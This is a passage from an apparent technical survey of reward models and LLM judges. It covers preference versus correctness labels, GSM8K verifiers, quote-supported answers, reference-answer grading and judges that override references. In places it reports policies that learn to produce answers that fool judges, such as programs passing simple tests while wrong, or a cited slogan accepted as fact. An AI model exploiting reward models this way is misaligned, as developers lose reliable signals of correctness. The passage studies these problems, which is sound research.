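| Llama-4-Scout | 59.7% | 50.0% | 59.5% |

Kimi-K3 is 34 points better than Llama-4-Scout at recognising correct answers, yet the two models agree with human preferences about equally often. Human votes are noisy, which limits how high any judge could score in the last column. Even so, this pattern would be hard to explain if preference and correctness were the same thing.

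A high score on JudgeBench doesn't mean that a judge will catch errors in harder work. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested how well models find defects in difficult chains of reasoning. GPT-5.4 did best, with a balanced F1 of 83.9, a measure that combines the share of defects a judge finds with how often its reports are correct. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. It was usually right when it reported a defect, but it found only 62.5% of the defects. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the reference pass-or-fail grade on 85.5% of 200 cases. Both tests date from August 2026, and newer models may do better. These results suggest that strong judges notice well over the 50% of errors needed for a positive reward gap on such tasks, but still miss a substantial share.

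### When preferences do teach correctness

One objection is that the 30% detection rate describes careless raters. Experts with enough time and the relevant evidence would notice far more errors, and their labels would favour the correct answer. Pooling their votes would then help. If five raters each independently notice an error 70% of the time, a majority notices it 84% of the time.

The reading task that Wen and colleagues used supports this objection. For each question, three to five people worked without a time limit, and their combined verdict became the correct answer. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the same kind of passage but only three minutes per question, and they misjudged more than 40% of the answers even before reinforcement learning. The two groups were different people, but the time limit probably explains much of the difference.

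A rater who reads the passage, works out the answer and then chooses on that basis produces a correctness label in the format of a preference. The label is useful because of this checking, which the developer has paid for. A hurried choice looks the same in the dataset, so developers can tell little from the number of preference labels about how much correctness they contain. Even careful experts must sometimes choose between two correct answers, and those choices still train the reward model on their taste.

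### When preference is the criterion

Some tasks have no correct answer apart from the one a person prefers. Cao and colleagues include a question about which type of stand mixer to buy, with one short, practical answer and one lively personal story. All seven raters agreed that the first was more concise and the second more vivid, but three preferred the first, three preferred the second, and one abstained. Further checking would not settle which is better, because that depends on who is asking.

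Even a general reward model trained on large numbers of preferences can lack information about the person asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and each with a rubric of what that user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. Human raters gave both kinds of answer an average of at least 4.5 out of 5 for factual accuracy. On the user's own rubric, the answers that followed it averaged about 4.9 and the others about 1.5.

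The best general judge, again Gemini-3-Flash, picked the answer written for the user in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. Given the user's rubric and history, the same model reached 98% to 99%. That improvement is expected, since the rubric is what separates the two answers, but it shows that the judge could apply the criterion once it had it. Without the rubric, larger models weren't reliably better. In one family of scalar reward models, the version with 20 billion parameters did worse than the one with 7 billion in all three subjects.

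Judges without the rubric still beat chance because people's wishes overlap. One user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, which a sensible answer would probably include anyway. The answers that avoided the rubric were also rated slightly less helpful in general, so some of the 72% to 76% may reflect ordinary quality rather than personal taste.

When Ma and colleagues added a user's past questions to the judge's prompt, accuracy fell. They then trained a separate model to infer a likely rubric from that history. Adding this rubric to the prompt restored the lost accuracy and often improved on the original score. The history contained useful information, but the general judges needed it stated as an explicit criterion.

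A few hundred labels can also adapt a judge to a group's taste. Cao and colleagues used 256 labels from each of 17 datasets to adjust how much each quality of an answer counted, which raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's average agreement with the labels from 63.8% to 67.8%. The right weights varied by dataset. Longer answers tended to win in one collection of AI preferences and to lose in a set built from benchmark results. On JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness, reweighting with all the training labels lowered the judges' average agreement from 73.2% to 70.9%, and Kimi-K3's from 93.5% to 80.5%.

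## What training data must contain for a reward model to learn correctness

A judge that makes the same mistake as the policy in pricing Tim's streaming bundle is missing information, so changing how much each quality of an answer counts, as Cao and colleagues did with their labels, doesn't help. The developer has to work out what information is missing and where it could come from.

### The argument for task data

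The argument has three steps:

1. To score correctness, a judge needs the criterion, the item facts, and familiarity with the errors that the policy makes.
2. Each of these has to come from pretraining, from the reward model's own training data, from the scoring input, or from computation by the judge.
3. If the other sources lack one of them, training data from the task has to supply it.

Familiarity with errors means having learned what the policy's wrong outputs tend to look like, for example that they skip words such as "each", as the 42-dollar solution to Tim's problem did. This requirement is less strict than the other two, because a judge that has established that the answer is 34 can reject 42 without having seen that mistake before. But knowing where solutions usually go wrong helps a lot when a judge can't reliably solve the problem or has to find a single bad step in a long proof.

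The sources in step 2 have different strengths. Pretraining covers public knowledge, such as the capital of Spain. Training data from the task consist of labeled outputs. The scoring input is the prompt, the output, and anything else the judge reads when it scores, such as a reference answer or search results. Computation covers whatever the judge can work out from the other three.

Step 3 needs a restriction. Labels can teach a model a criterion, because the same rule applies to the next prompt, but they can't teach it the item facts of a new prompt. Suppose a shop refunds purchases made within the last 30 days, 60% of the customers who ask are within the limit, and the judge's input leaves out the purchase date. The judge does best by always treating "yes, you can have a refund" as correct, which is right 60% of the time. Increasing the number of labels from a hundred to a million would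 make its estimate of that 60% more exact but wouldn't raise its accuracy, because one customer's purchase date doesn't reveal another's. To raise it, the shop has to put the date into the scoring input.

The 30-day limit is also a fact, but a judge can learn it from labels because it is the same for every customer. So the restriction applies only to facts that don't recur across prompts.

### A refund policy, a program and a sum

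Suppose the shop's refund policy is private. Pretraining can't teach the judge this policy and may mislead it, because the judge has read many other shops' policies and may assume that this one is typical. The judge can't work out the time limit by reasoning either, so the limit has to come from the training data or the scoring input. If the shop has 100 labelled decisions on purchases spread evenly over 90 days, a judge trained on them could locate the limit to within about two days. Pasting one sentence of the policy into the judge's prompt gives the limit exactly. The shop can edit that sentence when the limit changes, whereas labels made under the old limit would then be wrong.

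Labels are still useful for what the document leaves out. Staff may routinely allow extra days when a parcel arrives late, and a judge could learn this from their decisions. Labels on the assistant's own replies could also show a recurring error, such as promising refunds to customers who sound upset.

For a program that has to pass hidden tests, the criterion is simple and the item facts are the correct outputs for the tested inputs. If the problem statement is complete, those outputs follow from it, and a strong judge could check them by tracing the program. But if the statement doesn't specify what to return for an empty list, the correct output depends on the tests, and the judge can only guess it. Labels help if the test writers followed a convention across problems, such as always returning 0, but not if they made the choice for just one problem.

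A developer who has tests can usually run them during training instead of using a learned judge. A learned judge is useful where tests are missing or too slow to run, and the training data it needs depends heavily on the errors the policy typically makes. Wen and colleagues trained policies that wrote programs that passed simple tests but were still wrong. A judge trained only on programs that crash would be poorly prepared to detect such errors.

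A mathematics problem that the judge can solve requires the least training data from its task. The judge learned the criterion and the methods in pretraining and can compute the answer from the numbers in the prompt, so data from the task add little. How much they add depends on the judge as much as on the task. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o picked the correct answer about as often as it could solve the problems itself, so when a problem was beyond its ability, it lacked the item fact, the correct answer, even though the prompt contained everything needed to derive it.

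### The GSM8K classifier, stage by stage

In 2021, the language models available as judges could not reliably do school arithmetic. A fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters solved about 21% of the test problems in GSM8K, the dataset that Cobbe and colleagues built. Strong models no longer need help with such problems, but the pipeline is still a good example because it is clear where each kind of information enters.

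| Stage | What the researchers did | Information that entered |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Paid contractors to write problems and solutions | Item facts for the training problems |
| Preparing the policy | Fine-tuned a language model on the written solutions | Methods for school arithmetic |
| Sampling | Drew 100 solutions per problem from that model | The policy's own right and wrong solutions |
| Labelling | Compared each final answer with the written one | The criterion, applied to each solution |
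| Training | Trained a classifier to predict the labels | None that was new |
| Scoring | Ranked 100 solutions to each new problem | The new problem and its solutions, without the answer |

The reference answers had to be checked first, because one wrong answer can mislabel all 100 solutions to its problem. Other contractors re-solved every problem, and the researchers fixed or discarded those where the answers differed. In a second check on a smaller set, contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of problems.

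The researchers trained the policy for only two passes through the data. Further training made its single best guess more accurate but its samples more alike, so the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell. A classifier learns most from problems that have both right and wrong solutions, and a policy with similar samples produces fewer such problems.

At the last stage, the classifier had no answer to compare the solutions with. Even so, a 6-billion-parameter policy, with a classifier of the same size choosing among 100 of its solutions, slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The classifier had therefore learned something that carried over to new problems.

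With a small training set, the classifier gave no benefit. Cobbe and colleagues believe that it memorised the correct answers to the training problems before it learned anything general about sound reasoning. A classifier that has memorised the answer "34" can correctly label all 100 solutions to that problem, but this doesn't help it with the next one. The classifier became useful when it was trained on more problems. Training it to predict correctness after every token also helped. A version that predicted correctness only at the end of a solution soon overfitted, while the per-token version learned more slowly but ended up better. The researchers suspect that predicting correctness throughout the solution pushes the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the final number.

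Some of what carried over was probably specific to one policy's errors. Starting the classifier from the fine-tuned policy worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. A small classifier also remained effective with a much larger policy, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suggest that it often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" to distinguish between solutions from the same policy. Such heuristics can become outdated during reinforcement learning because the policy's errors change, and the classifier then needs new examples.

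### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The labels in this pipeline depend only on the final number. If the correct method is to multiply 2 by 2, a solution that adds 2 and 2 also gets 4, and the comparison marks it correct.

When solutions are marked correct because their final answer is right, the share of them with faulty reasoning depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose faulty reasoning reaches the right answer 5% of the time. If 20 of 100 solutions are sound, 4 of the other 80 will also be marked correct, so 17% of the solutions marked correct are faulty. On a harder problem where only 2 of 100 are sound, about 5 faulty solutions will be marked correct, and the share rises to 71%. On a yes-or-no question where guessing succeeds half the time, the share is 67% even with 20 sound solutions.

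Flawed solutions that occasionally reach the right answer by chance do limited harm to a classifier with enough data. If solutions with a certain flaw are right 5% of the time, the classifier learns to score them at about 0.05, which is low enough. A faulty method that reliably gives the right answer on the training problems is more serious. For example, if most of the multiplication problems use 2 and 2, solutions that add instead will usually be labeled correct, and the classifier will learn to accept adding. Varying the numbers removes this coincidence, and labels on individual steps, like those Lightman and colleagues collected, address the problem directly.

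A classifier trained on labels based only on the final answer can still give a low score to a solution with a faulty explanation. This happened in one of five examples that Cobbe and colleagues picked by hand, where the solution reached the right number. The low score counts as a mistake under the labels, but a reader of the explanation would agree with it.

### Answers that come with a quote

A judge can't use arithmetic to check an answer about where people first domesticated goats. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) made the policy supply evidence for factual questions like this. Their 280-billion-parameter policy, GopherCite, searches the web and gives each answer with a verbatim quote from a page it found.

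The reward model has 7 billion parameters. It reads the question, the answer and the quote, but not the rest of the page. Human raters recorded whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported", meaning the quote was enough to establish the whole answer. They also chose which of two answers they preferred. The reward model learned to predict these ratings and preferences from 33,242 comparisons, about 27,400 of them rated by people.

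The quote therefore supplies the facts about each item, and the judge only has to learn from the labels whether a quote supports an answer. Recognizing that "adapted from the wild bezoar ibex (Capra aegagrus) in western Asia" answers the question requires no prior knowledge of goats. The raters judged samples from the researchers' best current models, and the researchers collected more as the models improved, so the labels also covered the policy's own errors.

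The policy had been trained only on good examples, before any reinforcement learning. On 115 questions that people had typed into a search engine, raters found its first answer both plausible and supported 50.4% of the time. When the reward model chose the best of 64 answers, this rose to 80.0%, close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence that human annotators had selected.

But an answer can be supported by a quote and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the slogan. This answer meets roughly the criterion that the reward model learned, and nothing in the quote shows that the claim is false.

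The policy also determines which evidence the judge sees. A refund assistant could quote the sentence that allows returns within 30 days and leave out the next one, which excludes opened headphones. A judge that reads only the quote would have no basis for marking the answer wrong.

### Mismatched passages

The other 5,800 or so comparisons in GopherCite's training data came from a fact-checking dataset and needed no new ratings. Some gave the same answer on both sides, with a real quote on one side and random sentences on the other. The researchers had created this mismatch themselves, so they could assign the preference without asking raters. When they checked 50 of the automatically built comparisons, they agreed with the assigned preference 87% of the time.

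Krishna (2023), in *Prompt Generate Train (PGT)*, proposes building a whole reward dataset in this way from a company's private documents. A language model reads a passage p and writes a question q with its answer a. A search then finds other passages, p′, that don't contain the answer, and the language model writes a′, an explanation of why p′ can't answer the question. The reward model reads a passage, the question and a response, and learns rankings such as

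score(p, q, a) > score(p′, q, a)

score(p′, q, a′) > score(p′, q, a)

In the first ranking, the answer "30 days" ranks above the same answer attached to a passage about delivery times. In the second, "the documents don't cover this" ranks higher when the passage doesn't cover the question. The reward model is a version of BERT with well under 1 billion parameters. It doesn't have to memorise the company's policies because its input includes the relevant passage each time it scores a response.

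Krishna reports no results, so whether this works is unknown. The most likely weakness is that the errors in the training data may not resemble the ones a real assistant makes. An assistant would seldom answer a refund question from a passage about delivery, but it might well apply the ordinary 30-day limit to a member who has 60 days. Training on mismatched passages would prepare the reward model for that mistake only if some of the passages were nearly right.

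### Labels on the error itself

A preference between two long answers doesn't show which sentence was wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues asked annotators to mark the errors instead. The policy, T5-large (about 0.8 billion parameters), answered questions using passages supplied with them. Annotators marked the parts of each answer that were irrelevant or repetitive and the parts that were false or unverifiable, and noted any missing information. The researchers then trained a separate small reward model for each category, using about 2,800 annotated examples.

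The reward model that detects factual errors reads the passages, since it can't check facts without them. The one that detects irrelevance reads only the question and the answer.

The factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and the relevance model 69.6% of its shorter segments. The model for missing information picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while one trained on overall preferences predicted the annotators' choice only 57.2% of the time (guessing would get 50%). These accuracies measure different things, and "which answer is more complete?" may be an easier question than "which is better?". Marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question. Annotators also agreed with one another more on specific errors than on overall preferences, which is a reason to collect error labels, because a model can't learn a criterion that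 its labellers apply inconsistently.

Human evaluators found fewer factual errors in answers from policies trained on the three separate rewards than in answers from those trained on the preference reward. The advantage in overall quality was slight. Evaluators preferred the answer from the policy trained on separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and the answer from the policy trained on the preference reward in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

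Wu and colleagues didn't use their reward models to score ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, because models trained on T5-large's outputs might not generalise to ChatGPT's. The criterion and passages would have been the same, and only the writing style and typical errors would have differed.

### Fewer labels with expert-chosen features

Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*, built a reward model for summaries of customers' product reviews. Before collecting any preferences, they took most of the criterion for a good summary from experts at an online retailer, who named seven properties, including coverage of the product's features, faithfulness to the reviewers' opinions and freedom from invented content. Mistral-7B, a general language model, scored each summary on all seven. A small neural network, which needed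 only 940 human preferences for training, then turned the scores into a reward.

The claim of 21 times fewer labels than usual is based on a comparison with the smallest public preference dataset, which has about 20,000 labels and covers a different task, so it isn't a measured saving on review summarization. Nobody trained an ordinary reward model on 20,000 preferences about review summaries to see whether it did better.

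On two revised benchmarks, a policy trained only on example summaries, with no reward, scored 18.1 and 17.6 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with reference summaries. A policy rewarded with a plain average of the seven scores, which uses no preference labels, scored 18.8 and 18.4. The policy trained with the 940 preferences scored 19.2 and 18.8. By this measure, the experts' list and Mistral's scores account for roughly 60% of the improvement, and the preference labels added the remaining 0.4 points.

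However, word overlap may understate the effect of the labels. The network learned to give the most weight to freedom from invented content, which matched the annotators' explanation of why they rejected summaries. On Mistral's score for this criterion, the resulting policy got 4.07, compared with 3.09 with the plain average. Mistral also supplied that score during training, so this isn't an independent check, but it suggests that 940 labels were enough to correct the balance between criteria. The method can't correct Mistral's own mistakes, because if Mistral misses an invented claim, the network receives a high score for that criterion and can't detect the error.

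### Reward models trained on web text

One objection to the argument is that a reward model can improve mathematics results without human labels. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on 11 million tokens of mathematical text from the web. The method splits each text in two and uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to teach the model to score the real continuation of the first part above continuations from other texts in the batch. A batch of 32 texts gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons.

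This raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points overall and 16.1 points in mathematics. The model's initial accuracy was low because its scoring layer was untrained, and its best overall score was 36.2. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 57.0.

The mismatched continuations had to be hard to reject. When the researchers cut texts only between sentences, their procedure tended to fill a batch with unrelated passages, and the overall gain was 0.8 points. Allowing cuts in mid-sentence kept more neighbouring passages from the same source together, which made the wrong continuations harder to reject and raised the gain to 7.7 points. The same would probably apply to Krishna's proposal, where a passage about members' refunds would be a more useful mismatch than one about delivery.

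Fan and colleagues also used the 7-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems:

| Source of the reward | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
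| Same model, untrained scoring layer | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Reward model trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The reward model trained on web text roughly matches Skywork-Reward-V2, which learned from 26 million curated preference pairs. But with the 3-billion-parameter policy, a reward model that had learned nothing about scoring (second row) produced 13.1 of the 15.2 points gained on MATH. Training on web text added 0.7 to 2.1 points across the four columns, much less than a comparison with the first row would suggest.

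The experiment shows that correctness information needn't come from labellers. It came from the people who wrote the web pages, whose mathematics is mostly right, and from Qwen2.5's pretraining, which included a lot of mathematics. Step 2 of the argument allows for both sources. The result counts more against the claim that a judge must be familiar with the policy's errors, because the rejected continuations were not policy outputs and the reward model was still somewhat useful. None of this would apply to a private refund policy, because no web page contains it.

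### Does a reward model add information?

Another objection comes from information theory and applies to reward models of every kind. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that processing data can't increase the information they contain about something else. Write T for the truth about which outputs are good, D for the labelled data and R for a reward model computed from D alone. Then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; D)

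where I(T; D) measures how much D reduces uncertainty about T. The policy's own samples add nothing either, since they come from the policy and not from the world. So why not skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, training a policy using a reward model produces exactly the same policy as training it directly. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

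In practice, training a separate reward model first helps. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this with human preferences between summaries. One policy learned directly from the preferences, using direct preference optimisation. For another, a reward model trained on the same preferences ranked 25 new summaries per prompt, and the policy learned from the best and worst of these with the same loss. GPT-4o then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. At 1.4 billion parameters, the directly trained policy won 49.7% of comparisons, or 52.2% with twice the training. Training that policy further on the reward model's rankings raised its win rate to 59.3%, without any new human labels.

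The explanation that held up in the paper's tests is that checking can be easier to learn than generating. A rule for recognising a good summary may be much simpler than a procedure for writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples. The reward model learns the simple rule, and reinforcement learning then finds outputs that satisfy it. One result supporting this is that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model selected summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a reward model of the policy's size, whereas a larger policy improved the results.

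The inequality still holds, but it doesn't measure how hard information is to use. The text of Tim's problem already determines the answer, so working out 34 adds no information in the theorem's sense. But a judge that hasn't done the sum can't tell 34 from 42, which is why computation counts as a source in step 2. A real reward model also has information beyond the labels in D, from its pretraining and from each new prompt.

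If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as generating. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the task was to write two-word summaries, and the reward model raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the correct score for a summary was its ROUGE-L overlap with one particular human-written summary, which neither the policy nor the reward model could see. Direct training reached a ROUGE-L of 0.354, and adding the reward model gave 0.352.

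These tests used small models and a single summarisation dataset, and their results could have other explanations. But the unseen summaries are a clear example of facts about a particular item that preference labels on other prompts can't supply. To score a new output accurately, the reward model would have needed the exact wording of a text that was in neither its training data nor its input. If the input had included that text, a short program could have computed the score.

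## Giving the reward model reference answers, rubrics or tools at scoring time

A judge given the reference answer, 34, doesn't have to work out the price of Tim's streaming bundle. It only has to find the final amount in the policy's solution, 42, and see that it differs from 34. The score becomes r(x, a, y) instead of r(x, y), where a is the reference answer. Because the reference answer supplies the facts specific to each problem, a general judge can score problems in law or chemistry without reward data from those subjects, as long as someone has established the answers.

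A judge that compares a solution with a reference answer mostly needs to understand the end of the solution, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself and get every step right. Comparing still takes some skill, since the policy may write √8 where the reference has 2√2.

### With and without the reference answer

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference answer helps the judge. It uses 1,000 reasoning problems with known answers. Each problem has one correct and one incorrect solution by a language model, and at least two people checked every solution. The judge sees one solution at a time and decides whether it is correct, so guessing scores 50%.

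| Judge | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 55.4% |

A 4-billion-parameter judge given the reference answer beat a 235-billion-parameter judge without it by about 12 points. Llama-3.2-3B gained much less from the reference, probably because it can't even compare answers with it reliably.

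Math-verify, a rule-based checker given the same references, scored 67.0%. It was right 85.6% of the time when the answer was a number but only 51.6% of the time when it was text, which is close to chance. A learned judge can therefore help most on tasks with text answers.

Yan and colleagues also assembled a harder set of 1,000 solutions on which five strong judges had disagreed. Of these, 709 were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6% with the reference in its prompt, and the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 87.9%. Common mistakes included rejecting a correct list because its items were in a different order and rejecting a correct expression because it wasn't simplified.

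Such mistakes affect training. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with several judges. The judges that did well on VerifyBench led to larger gains in mathematics, and weak ones could leave the policy worse than before training.

### Questions the judge can't answer

An average over all questions understates how much a reference helps on the hard ones, so Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, separated the questions a judge could answer from the ones it couldn't. They used 160 business and finance questions written with specialists and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six language models answered them, and three analysts with finance degrees marked each response. Five of the models then served as judges.

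The study measures agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

p is the share of verdicts that agree and e is the share that would agree by chance, so a score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table covers choosing between a correct and an incorrect response.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
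|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

If both verdicts are equally common, a kappa of 0.30 means 65% agreement and 0.83 means about 92%. GPT-4o judged answers poorly on questions it got wrong itself, and giving it its own wrong answer as a reference made its judgments worse. Qwen2.5-7B with human-written references agreed with the analysts more closely than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

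A model can write the reference answers, as long as they are correct. References that GPT-4o wrote and people approved worked nearly as well as human-written ones, but unchecked references are risky. GPT-4 wrote the 40 references in MT-Bench, and 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference contains a sign error and gives the area as 0 instead of 3, so a judge that followed it would reject every correct solution. When Krumdick and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong references, the judges rejected many correct responses, and in some cases a slightly wrong reference did more harm than an unrelated one.

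A reference-based judge also needs an answer for every prompt it scores, whereas Cobbe and colleagues' classifier needed answers only for its training problems. Creating each finance question and its answer for *No Free Labels* took about an hour. At that rate, 30,000 training prompts would take about 30,000 hours, and labelling outputs to train a classifier might well take less time.

### Training a small judge to compare

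Exam questions avoid most of this work because they already come with answers. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *RM-OPD*, used two large Chinese collections, which they translated into English. One has 773,000 school mathematics problems, and the other has 638,000 college-level questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. The college questions were originally multiple-choice, and the researchers removed the wrong options so that the policy had to write its own answer.

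Many of the reference answers are hard for a program to match. In the mathematics test set they average 34 to 54 words, depending on school level, compared with one word in GSM8K. By the researchers' count, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the college questions have a single numerical answer that a rule could check.

The judge reads the question, the last line of the output and the reference, and answers yes or no. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could do this without further training, but it is expensive to run, so Su and colleagues trained a smaller replacement:

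1. They took 20,000 prompts from each collection and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on them by reinforcement learning, sampling four outputs per prompt.
2. The 72-billion-parameter judge compared each output with the reference. This produced 160,000 judgments on outputs from a policy that was changing as it learned.
3. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict those judgments.
4. They left the 40,000 prompts out of all later training and used the small judge to train new policies.

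No person labelled any outputs. The researchers checked the large judge by comparing its verdicts with GPT-4o's. Agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 on the college questions.

The main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 prompts from each collection. The table gives the results for RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, compares several outputs for the same prompt. A yes-or-no reward is 1 or 0. A graded reward is the probability the judge assigns to "yes" or, for the rule-based checker, the word overlap between the output and the reference.

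| Source of the reward | Mathematics, yes-or-no | Mathematics, graded | College subjects, yes-or-no | College subjects, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 58.5% | 44.6% | 26.3% | 16.6% |
| 72B judge | 61.6% | 62.4% | 28.4% | 30.6% |
| Trained 7B judge | 63.0% | 62.9% | 28.1% | 30.0% |

Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 43.4% in mathematics and 15.0% on the college questions. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 47.4% and 22.6% when it answered the questions itself. It therefore gave useful rewards on questions that it mostly couldn't solve, and the policies trained with those rewards ended up more accurate than it was.

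The 160,000 judgments were worth collecting because they made a small judge nearly as effective as a much larger one. In mathematics, the policy reached only 58.8% with an untrained 7-billion-parameter judge, compared with 62.7% with the 72-billion-parameter judge. With the trained 7-billion-parameter judge, it reached 62.5% in the comparable run. The small judge mainly had to learn how to compare answers, which the large one could already do well enough, because the reference supplied the facts about each question.

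In a longer run with yes-or-no rewards, the two kinds of reward moved further apart:

| Training prompts | Mathematics, rule-based | Mathematics, 7B judge | College subjects, rule-based | College subjects, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

However, the rule-based checker was a weak baseline because it tests whether the reference text appears in the output, so a correct answer worded differently gets no reward. When references are dozens of words long, this probably teaches the policy to imitate their wording, which might explain the decline. A program that first extracted the final answer from each reference would be a stronger baseline. Even against the rule-based checker, the 7-billion-parameter judge led by only half a point in mathematics at 60,000 prompts.

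The trained judge also worked on two datasets it wasn't trained on. Policies trained with it scored 39.8% on NaturalReasoning and 44.0% on WebInstruct, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% for policies trained with the rule-based checker. The judge's ability to compare answers evidently carries over to new questions. However, this test didn't include an untrained judge, so it doesn't show how much the distillation contributed.

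All these scores may also be inflated, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both supplied the judgments that trained the small judge and graded the final results. If Qwen tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, the small judge may have learned to accept it too, and a policy that learned to produce such answers would look more accurate than it is. The agreement with GPT-4o makes large errors of this kind less likely, but GPT-4o is also a language model and may make some of the same ones.

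VerifyBench offers a partial check because its labels come from people. The small judge scored 94.0% there, slightly above its teacher's 92.4%. On the harder set, it scored 72.2% and its teacher 62.4%. Disagreements among five models, including the teacher, determined which solutions were in that set, which probably lowered the teacher's score. These results suggest that the small judge can compare answers, but they don't confirm the accuracy of the policies it trained.

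### Judges that override the reference

Supplying a fact doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told the judges to grade by the reference they were given. In one example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with either another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or a random person from the same dataset. The judge should then mark answers naming the replacement as correct and answers naming Buffon as wrong.

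They tested 13 judges on four sets of factual questions. The table shows accuracy on science questions before and after the swap:

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% → 35.1% | 84.7% → 69.1% |

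The judges most often failed by rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. They had no trouble with the comparison itself, since their accuracy barely changed when the new reference was the answer they would have given. Accuracy also dropped less for facts that change quickly, which a model is likely to have learned less firmly in pretraining.

Better prompts helped only partly. On the random science swaps, a more direct instruction to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2. On the plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning cut the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8.

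Random replacements are unrealistic, since no dataset gives an unrelated person's name as the answer to a science question. Plausible replacements are closer to what happens on a specialised task. If a shop has an unusual refund policy, the developer supplies it because pretraining would mislead the judge, but an older judge is most likely to ignore the policy when it conflicts with pretraining. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, so the problem is probably small for the strongest models of late 2026. It still matters for the cheaper judges that developers often use for reinforcement learning.

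A judge that always followed its reference could misgrade responses when the reference was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that some judges recognized a wrong reference, ignored it and graded the response correctly. How closely a judge should follow references depends on whether the developer trusts them more than the judge's own knowledge. Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning judges on examples where the two conflict. Those examples would train judges to follow references in general and needn't come from the task being scored.

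### References that leave out correct answers

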